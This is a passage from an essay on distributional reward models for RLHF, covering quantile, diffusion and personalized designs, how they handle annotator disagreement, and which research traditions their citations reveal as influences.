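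A deeper weakness is that the labels don't measure what the theory requires, which is the share of people for whom a response clears each threshold. In the experiments, an AI model scored each response once, and Fang and colleagues put the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. Each response therefore has a single verdict, and the labels contain no disagreement. The anchors fix the scale, but with these labels a wide curve could mean that the AI's verdict was hard to predict rather than that people disagreed. Asking several people to rate each response as bad, normal or good would fit the theory much better. Not every response would need these ratings, because the method kept most of its advantage with half the anchor labels.

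The spread still helped in choosing answers. When Fang and colleagues picked the best of up to 64 responses, a separate, larger reward model scored their picks higher if they ranked responses by lower percentiles of the curve instead of the mean.

### Drawing scores out of noise

A bell curve has one peak, so it can't represent two camps. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, published in September, borrowed a method from image generators that does not fix the shape in advance. During training, they mix each real score $r_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

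$$r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, r_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original remains. A small network receives the noisy score, the noise level and a representation of the prompt and response, and learns to predict the noise. To score a new response, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. If similar responses in the training data scored either 0.2 or 0.9, some random starts should end near 0.2 and others near 0.9. The model does this 32 times, and the results form the distribution.

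The diffusion model averaged 66.2 across six benchmark scores, compared with 64.1 for a version of Dorka's quantile model and 62.3 for ArmoRM. Its lead over the quantile model depends on one benchmark, RMB, where it scored 78.0 and the quantile model scored 61.1. Without RMB, the quantile model is ahead by about 0.8 points. Skywork-Reward-V2, a conventional single-score model trained on much more data, averaged 76.9.

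The comparison with people is more relevant here. Wang and colleagues used the version of HelpSteer2 that keeps each annotator's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4. For 43% of responses, the helpfulness ratings were at least two points apart. They compared the model's draws with the real ratings, and did the same for a baseline that predicts the overall distribution of ratings for every response. Lower is better:

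| Quality | Prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon | Manhattan |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness | Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness | Same distribution for every response | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Correctness | Diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness | Same distribution for every response | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

For helpfulness, the model was closer to the annotators on all three measures. For correctness, it was closer only on the Wasserstein distance, which penalizes near misses less than large errors. Access to the response helped the model place ratings near the right values, but not always in the right proportions. Wang and colleagues did not include the quantile model, the bell-curve models or a classifier trained directly on rating shares in this test, so it doesn't establish that diffusion predicts disagreement better than those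 methods.

The model's distributions split into separate clusters for 63.2% of responses that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, and for 37.6% of those whose ratings were within one point of each other. Splits were more common when people disagreed, but they also occurred too often when people roughly agreed for a developer to treat them as proof of disagreement.

### Working out who is judging

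None of these designs accounts for which annotator produced a judgment. Poddar and colleagues' *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced variational preference learning, which infers an annotator's preferences from several of their comparisons. One network summarizes those comparisons as a distribution over a short list of numbers. The reward model receives a list drawn from that distribution along with the prompt and response, so it can score the same response differently for different people.

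A simplified version with two types of people shows how the inference works. Suppose one type prefers blunt answers 80% of the time, the other only 20%, and they are equally common. After someone has picked the blunt answer twice, the probability that they belong to the first type is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.94$$

Variational preference learning does not use a fixed list of user types. The model learns to predict a person's choices, and training penalizes summaries of that person that stray far from a standard bell curve. This penalty keeps the model from memorizing individuals.

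PAL, a pluralistic alignment framework that Chen and colleagues introduced the same year, describes each person as a blend of a few shared prototypes. Someone might be 70% like a prototype that values directness and 30% like one that values tact. People who have made few comparisons benefit because everyone's data helps define the prototypes.

Both methods try to recover part of what *Distributional Preference Learning* calls the hidden context, instead of averaging over it. They need a record of which comparisons came from the same person, though not that person's name or demographics. Jury learning and the recommender systems for hate speech had used the same kind of record. Many RLHF datasets lack it, or have too few judgments from each person.

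Halpern and colleagues object that personalized methods sometimes depend on strong assumptions about how people differ, and that a chatbot fitted to each user could create echo chambers. They also doubt that people's preferences are stable enough for methods that assign annotators to groups. Pairwise calibration avoids this last problem because its reward functions don't have to represent any particular person, but for the same reason, developers can't use it to determine which function suits a new user.

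### Back to one score

The designs give a developer different things to work with:

| Design | Output | Data needed | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPRM | Shares of six categories | Many people's category votes on each response | Set a separate penalty for each kind of complaint |
| Quantile model | 19 percentiles | Ratings of single responses | Penalize answers with very low percentiles |
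| Bell curves from three models | Mean and spread, plus gaps between models | Ratings of single responses | Set aside scores that the models may have guessed |
| Pairwise-calibrated set | Several scores, each with a weight | Vote shares for each pair | Train a chatbot on each function |
| Bell curve with anchors | Mean and spread on a fixed scale | Vote shares, plus two labels per response | Compare disagreement between prompts |
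| Diffusion model | Any number of sampled scores | Ratings or comparisons | Estimate percentiles and look for clusters |
| Variational preference learning, PAL | A score for each person | Several comparisons per person | Personalize answers |

However, reinforcement learning usually needs one number per response, which most of these methods produce by averaging. Li and colleagues multiply each category's share by its reward and add the results. An answer that 80% of people find helpful and harmless, and 20% find unhelpful and harmful, gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2. An answer that 80% find neutral and harmless, and 20% find unhelpful but harmless, gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.2. Training on the average therefore rewards a chatbot equally for both answers, although a fifth of people consider the first one harmful.

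Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this average reflects how strongly the minority dislikes an answer. If 60% of people score one answer 1 and the rest score it −3, its average is −0.6, so it ranks below an answer that everyone scores 0.5, even though most people prefer the first. That may be the right result, but it depends on the developer's choice of −3 for a harmful answer and on treating one person's −3 as equal to another's.

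A developer can keep some information about the spread in a single score by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. When Wang and colleagues used this score to choose the best of several responses, accuracy rose by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Letting the model abstain helped far more. When they dropped the 30% of RMB's helpfulness comparisons where the two responses' reward distributions overlapped most, accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. A developer can send the dropped comparisons to people to judge, though a chatbot can't abstain from answering its users so easily.

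Pairwise calibration postpones the averaging until after training. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users answers from several chatbots, letting them choose one chatbot, or picking one for them at random according to the weights. Random picking preserves the annotators' proportions over many conversations, but a user with an unpopular preference will usually get an answer meant for someone else.

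## What the reward-model papers cite and who wrote them

The reward models in the previous sections are more alike than the citations in their papers. Some of the models' creators were motivated by annotator disagreement research, while others cite none of it. Most of the formulas came from other fields.

A paper may cite earlier work because that work motivated the project or supplied its method, its data or a baseline. A citation that only acknowledges related work is the weakest evidence of influence. The table shows what the citations in five papers were for.

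| Paper | Disagreement research | Safety work on several principals | Social choice and paired comparisons | Distributional reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2023 | Related work, two papers | Related work, one paper | Method | None |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | None | None | Bradley-Terry formula, as background | One paper in the reference list, no role in the main text |
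| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Motive, and a precedent for classifying causes | None | Related work | None |
| Halpern and colleagues, 2025 | Motive, and some test prompts | Related work, DeepMind's consensus system | Method | None |
| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | Motive | None | Method | None |

All five also cite ordinary RLHF papers. Nearly everyone who builds reward models does, so those citations don't help to separate the possible sources.

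### Two references out of 52

Two of the 52 references in Siththaranjan and colleagues' paper concern annotator disagreement. One is Fleisig, Abebe and Klein's hate speech model, and the other is Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé's method for choosing which items need several labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite both in one clause of the related-work section. Both date from 2023, and the list includes no older work from the field, such as CrowdTruth, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study of inference or Plank's work on human label variation. Ten other references are about estimating scores or rankings from comparisons, and eight are about voting, incentives or social choice.

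The researchers drew on earlier work to interpret their main result. They cite Rajkumar and Agarwal's 2014 paper right after the theorem about Borda count. To connect their version of Borda count to the usual one, they cite works including an essay on voting systems from the University of Kansas and an introductory mathematics textbook. For the incentive to misreport preferences, they cite a 1998 paper by the philosopher Michael Dummett.

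"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" cites no earlier work as the source of distributional preference learning (DPL). It presents the method as a response to its own theorem that a missing variable can distort the scores. A developer first needs to detect such a variable, and a wide distribution is a sign of one. Much of the paper's vocabulary, including "missing features" and "explained variance", comes from regression, and a statistician could have reached the same design without reading any research on annotators.

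Disagreement between people is still prominent in the paper, whose introduction gives the annotator's identity as its first example of hidden context. But the researchers cite Bai and colleagues' work on Anthropic's assistant as evidence that annotators differ. RLHF developers had published their own agreement rates, so researchers could notice the problem without NLP research.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' choice of data also suggests that disagreement between people was not their main target. At least two preference datasets with several judgments per comparison existed by 2023. One came from OpenAI's summarization project, and Halpern and colleagues later used 3,217 pairs from it, with an average of 7.56 judgments each. The other was AlpacaFarm, which Zhang and colleagues mention as an earlier example of such a dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite both projects, but they tested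 DPL on Anthropic's data, where the hidden context was the labeling objective. This was a sensible way to test whether DPL could detect hidden context, because they knew what it should find. Researchers who had started from annotator disagreement would probably also have tested it on people who disagreed.

### Where the first team came from

Siththaranjan and Cassidy Laidlaw were at the University of California, Berkeley, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell was at MIT. Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had studied how machines can infer what people want from imperfect evidence. The paper cites four of their earlier works, all on this subject or on the danger of optimizing the wrong objective.

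One of the four is *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, which Hadfield-Menell co-wrote in 2020. The 2023 paper gives it no more space than the disagreement research, mentioning it once as an example of mechanism design, the study of rules that give people good incentives. But the self-citation is better evidence of influence, because Hadfield-Menell knew the work. The subjects also overlap, since the 2020 paper is about people who gain by misleading a robot, and the 2023 paper lists annotators' incentive to misreport among its main findings.

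Another of the four, *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) by Laidlaw and Anca Dragan, may be closer to the idea of DPL. People make the same kinds of mistakes repeatedly, but standard models of human behavior treat each departure from the best action as fresh random noise. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore used a distribution over the ways a person might consistently behave. DPL makes a similar change to the Bradley-Terry model by attributing surprising choices to something systematic that is missing from the model's input.

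The cautious scoring in the jailbreak test also has a precedent in safety research. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a robot treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer really wanted. The robot kept a distribution over possible intentions and avoided plans that would be terrible under some of them. It was uncertain about one designer's wishes, whereas DPL represents variation across hidden contexts. The 2023 paper doesn't cite this work, so the resemblance shows only that Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote both papers, had already combined a distribution of rewards with caution.

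The funding is consistent with the same background. Laidlaw held an AI fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and Hadfield-Menell held an early-career fellowship from Schmidt Sciences. Such fellowships support a person's general research, so they are weak evidence of where a particular idea came from.

In December 2023, Hadfield-Menell presented the work in a short talk, which the AI safety organization FAR.AI published. The talk starts from the assumption that people's preferences between summaries depend only on the summaries' quality. Hadfield-Menell then points out that they might also depend on many things about the annotators that aren't among the reward model's inputs. The only idea the talk explicitly takes from outside machine learning is Borda count, introduced as a way to run ranked-choice elections. The talk doesn't mention annotator disagreement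 research, but a few minutes is too short for a literature review. Hadfield-Menell also credits Laidlaw and Siththaranjan with leading the project, so their recollections would be better evidence of its origins.

The team had ways to hear about the NLP work. Siththaranjan and Hadfield-Menell co-wrote the July 2023 survey of RLHF's problems, which had already cited Baumler and colleagues. Fleisig and Klein were also at Berkeley. The team cites a 2023 paper on social media algorithms by Chenyan Jia and colleagues, including three people who had worked on jury learning (Michelle Lam, Jeff Hancock and Michael Bernstein). But it does not cite jury learning itself, the NLP system most like a distributional reward model. That omission would be strange if jury learning had inspired DPL.

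### Soft labels without the NLP literature

Li and colleagues are the best example of people reaching the same solution independently. Their model predicts the share of annotators who would put a response in each of six categories, so those shares are soft labels. Their 34 references include neither work on annotator disagreement nor the paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

They were motivated by both RLHF and business. They observed that developers had trained reward models on the opinions of a few selected annotators, citing OpenAI's projects and Meta's Llama 2. They also expected companies with many users to collect conflicting judgments of the same or similar answers. They wrote that making good use of these judgments would add to the "commercial value of crowd preference alignment", and said in a footnote that they were looking for commercial partners to test the method.

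They also took their methods from outside annotator disagreement research. They compare predicting the six shares to text classification, where cross-entropy is the usual loss, but use optimal transport instead. They cite computer vision work for softening overconfident labels. NLP researchers had been training on vote shares since 2012, but a team that knew ordinary classification could easily reinvent the practice.

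Li and colleagues' reference list includes *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos. An ordinary reinforcement learning system predicts the average total reward that will follow an action. Bellemare and colleagues instead predicted a distribution over that total, with probabilities on fixed, evenly spaced values. Li and colleagues never discuss this work in their main text, though a link seems natural because their model puts probabilities on six fixed rewards. The paper may have influenced them, or they may have cut the sentence that cited it and left it in the list.

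The reinforcement-learning design is closer to the categorical version of DPL, which also puts probabilities on evenly spaced scores, but Siththaranjan and colleagues don't cite that design. In reinforcement learning, the distribution's spread comes from chance events and the system's own later actions, while in DPL it comes from information about each judgment that is missing from the reward model's input.

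Dorka's quantile model draws much more clearly on distributional reinforcement learning, which supplied its technique. The motivation for it, that people's values differ, could have come from either NLP or RLHF.

Zhang and colleagues point out that variational preference learning and PAL, the two personalized methods from 2024, relied on simulated disagreement, as did DPL and several other methods. In these simulations, the researchers decided what each group of users liked and how common that group was. So for the first year or so, researchers could build reward models for people who disagree without using any of the datasets NLP researchers had made to study disagreement.

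### Where the two fields clearly meet

The strongest connection is in Zhang and colleagues' own paper, whose related-work section cites eleven studies of annotator disagreement, from Poesio and Artstein's 2005 work on ambiguous pronouns to a 2024 survey of perspectivism. Zhang and colleagues find that annotators disagree about refusals, and they relate this to earlier evidence that people's backgrounds affect what they find offensive. Their list of ten causes has a precedent in a 2022 classification of disagreements in natural language inference, which Marie-Catherine de Marneffe co-wrote. Ten years earlier, she and her colleagues had trained software to predict how readers would split.

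Zhang and colleagues drew their question and analysis largely from NLP, but they took the form of their reward model from Siththaranjan and colleagues. They started from the mean-and-variance version of DPL, which was also their baseline, and changed how it handles ties, strong preferences and correlated opinions. They cite no disagreement research when describing these changes, although they train on all the annotators' answers, much as NLP researchers had trained on soft labels.

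The authors' backgrounds help explain the combination. Valentina Pyatkin had studied how the design of an annotation task affects disagreement about the links between sentences, and had helped create MultiPref. Zhilin Wang, Yi Dong and Olivier Delalleau, all at NVIDIA, had worked on HelpSteer2, which was published without its largest disagreements. The paper they co-wrote with Pyatkin restored those disagreements.

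Halpern and colleagues came from social choice theory. Ariel Procaccia, one of the four authors, co-edited the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (2016), which the group cites for the setting of their hardness proof. In that proof, each response is a candidate and each annotator is a voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues, the DPL team, had cited *Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Procaccia, Itai Shapira and others. Halpern and colleagues cite the DPL team's hidden-context paper for the point that comparisons can't reveal who prefers what.

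The reward-model papers use disagreement research mainly to explain what is wrong with existing practice. They cite *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, among other works, for the claim that preference datasets usually reduce several votes to one label. They also list DICES, a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, but couldn't have used it in their experiments because those needed several people to compare the same two responses.

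They also call annotators' vote shares "soft labels", as NLP researchers do. For soft labels they cite work from image classification and preference learning, including a 2024 method for "soft preference labels", rather than the NLP studies that had compared ways of training on vote shares. Fang and colleagues then cite Halpern and colleagues for treating disagreement as informative soft labels. By 2026, a reader tracing the idea through reward-model papers would reach a group of social choice theorists in 2025 and might never find de Marneffe, Peterson or Uma.

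Fang and colleagues, who work in departments of statistics and data science, take their model from Thurstone and their convergence proof from a branch of statistics that estimates curves without fixing their shape in advance. The Thurstone paper they cite is *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), which applied paired comparisons to questions of value and is a companion to his better-known paper on the law of comparative judgment. Their work is also partly motivated by disagreement research, since the introduction cites jury learning for the claim that AI systems should account for differing preferences.

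Wang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and two other universities, built their reward model with diffusion, a method from image generation. Their reasons for wanting a distribution come from preference data and the Borda count theorem. They test whether the distribution matches people by comparing it with annotators' separate ratings, which Zhang and colleagues had released. NLP's concern with unmerged labels reached them through this dataset.

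### People who worked in both fields

Several researchers moved from annotator disagreement to feedback for language models, but mostly too late to have influenced the first distributional reward models.

| Person | Work on disagreement | Work on preferences or alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Röttger and Bertie Vidgen | Descriptive and prescriptive annotation, 2021 | Two papers on feedback and personalization, 2023 |
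| Tatsunori Hashimoto | Jury learning, 2022 | AlpacaFarm, 2023 |
| Mitchell Gordon | Jury learning, 2022 | *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, 2024 |
| Valentina Pyatkin | Effects of task design, 2023 | MultiPref and *Diverging Preferences*, 2024 |
| Rediet Abebe | Hate speech model, 2023 | *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 2025 |
| Barbara Plank | Several studies, 2014 to 2022 | *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, 2025 |

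Röttger and Vidgen are the most important early link. The 2022 InstructGPT paper thanks them for discussions and feedback. In October 2023, about two months before Hadfield-Menell's talk, they and three colleagues, with Hannah Rose Kirk as first author, published *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a review of how language models learn people's subjective preferences and values. If any publication carried ideas from NLP to the first distributional reward models, this review would be a good candidate, but Siththaranjan and colleagues do not cite it.

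Its influence is easier to find in later work. Halpern and colleagues cite the review for the claim that datasets usually merge votes. They also cite an earlier paper from the same group, *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), as a reason for keeping their set of reward functions small, which they did to limit the risk of echo chambers. Researchers who had studied annotator disagreement therefore influenced the reward model's design as well as the paper's introduction, though they did so through their work on personalization.

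Hashimoto, who wrote *Jury Learning* with six others, helped make the AlpacaFarm preference dataset a year later, before DPL. The dataset includes several judgments of the same pair, which shows that data about disagreement could move between the fields by 2023. It doesn't show that anyone used the dataset to develop a distributional reward model, and the DPL experiments didn't use it.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* appeared in February 2024, with Taylor Sorensen as first author. Its twelve authors include Gordon, the first author of *Jury Learning*, and Yejin Choi, who also co-wrote *Diverging Preferences*. The *Roadmap* became a common starting point for later work. Zhang and colleagues cite it in their opening sentence, and Fang and colleagues cite it beside *Jury Learning*.

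Halpern and colleagues also drew on it for their three ways of using several chatbots. They suggest showing a range of answers for open-ended advice and policy debates, choosing one chatbot for a personal assistant, and picking at random for creative work.

The *Roadmap* therefore affected how at least one team planned to use its reward models. But Gordon is one of its twelve authors, and the author list doesn't show which ideas he contributed. The *Roadmap* also came out after DPL.

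Abebe's work links disagreement research to social choice. She co-wrote the paper on hate speech, one of the two disagreement papers that the DPL paper cites. Two years later, she, Procaccia and others wrote *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, which extended a result from the DPL paper.

Plank moved the most directly from human label variation in NLP to the preference data behind RLHF. Her 2025 position paper with Xu and Santosh has the word *Selbstzweck*, German for "an end in itself", in its title, which describes three attitudes to label variation. People first treated it as noise, then as a useful signal, and Plank, Xu and Santosh argue that they should now preserve it for its own sake.

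*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) similarly linked safety research with social choice theory. Its co-authors include Vincent Conitzer, an economist and computer scientist whose work on voting the DPL team had cited, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. Safety research therefore had links of this kind to fields other than NLP, and its connection to voting predated the 2024 paper.

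### How much a reference list can show

Some citations only loosely match the claims they support. Fang and colleagues cite Baumler and colleagues among works showing that annotators from different backgrounds prefer different responses to the same prompt, but Baumler and colleagues proposed a way to decide which items need several labels. The citation shows that Fang and colleagues associated the work with disagreement, but not that they learned anything from it.

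Two papers that cite Anthropic's project also preserve the general point that people disagree but misstate who disagreed with whom. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators about 63% of the time. Wang and colleagues report this as agreement among annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite the project for high "intra-annotator" disagreement, which would mean that individual annotators contradicted themselves, though they may have meant disagreement between annotators.

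Missing citations can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues use a formula with the same correlation term as Thurstone's law, but their main text does not cite Thurstone. They evidently didn't need to, because the formula for the variance of a difference is standard in statistics textbooks. Soft labels may also have become standard enough to pass from one field to another without anyone remembering where they came from. Li and colleagues probably arrived at the idea independently, since they do not mention NLP, but the omission does not prove it.

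The influence of safety research is especially hard to measure this way, because RLHF drew on it from the start. Christiano and colleagues described their 2017 method as a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had introduced the year before. Anyone who improves a reward model builds partly on that work, whether or not they cite it. The table counts only safety research on serving several people, which is fairer to the other fields but leaves out most of what RLHF took from safety research.

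Social choice, statistics and annotation research also overlap. The DPL team cites a 2005 social choice paper by Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*. Conitzer and Sandholm treat votes as noisy observations of one correct outcome and ask which voting rules give the best guess at it. Dawid and Skene had made much the same assumption about observers in 1979, so an annotation researcher would recognize the paper's central problem.
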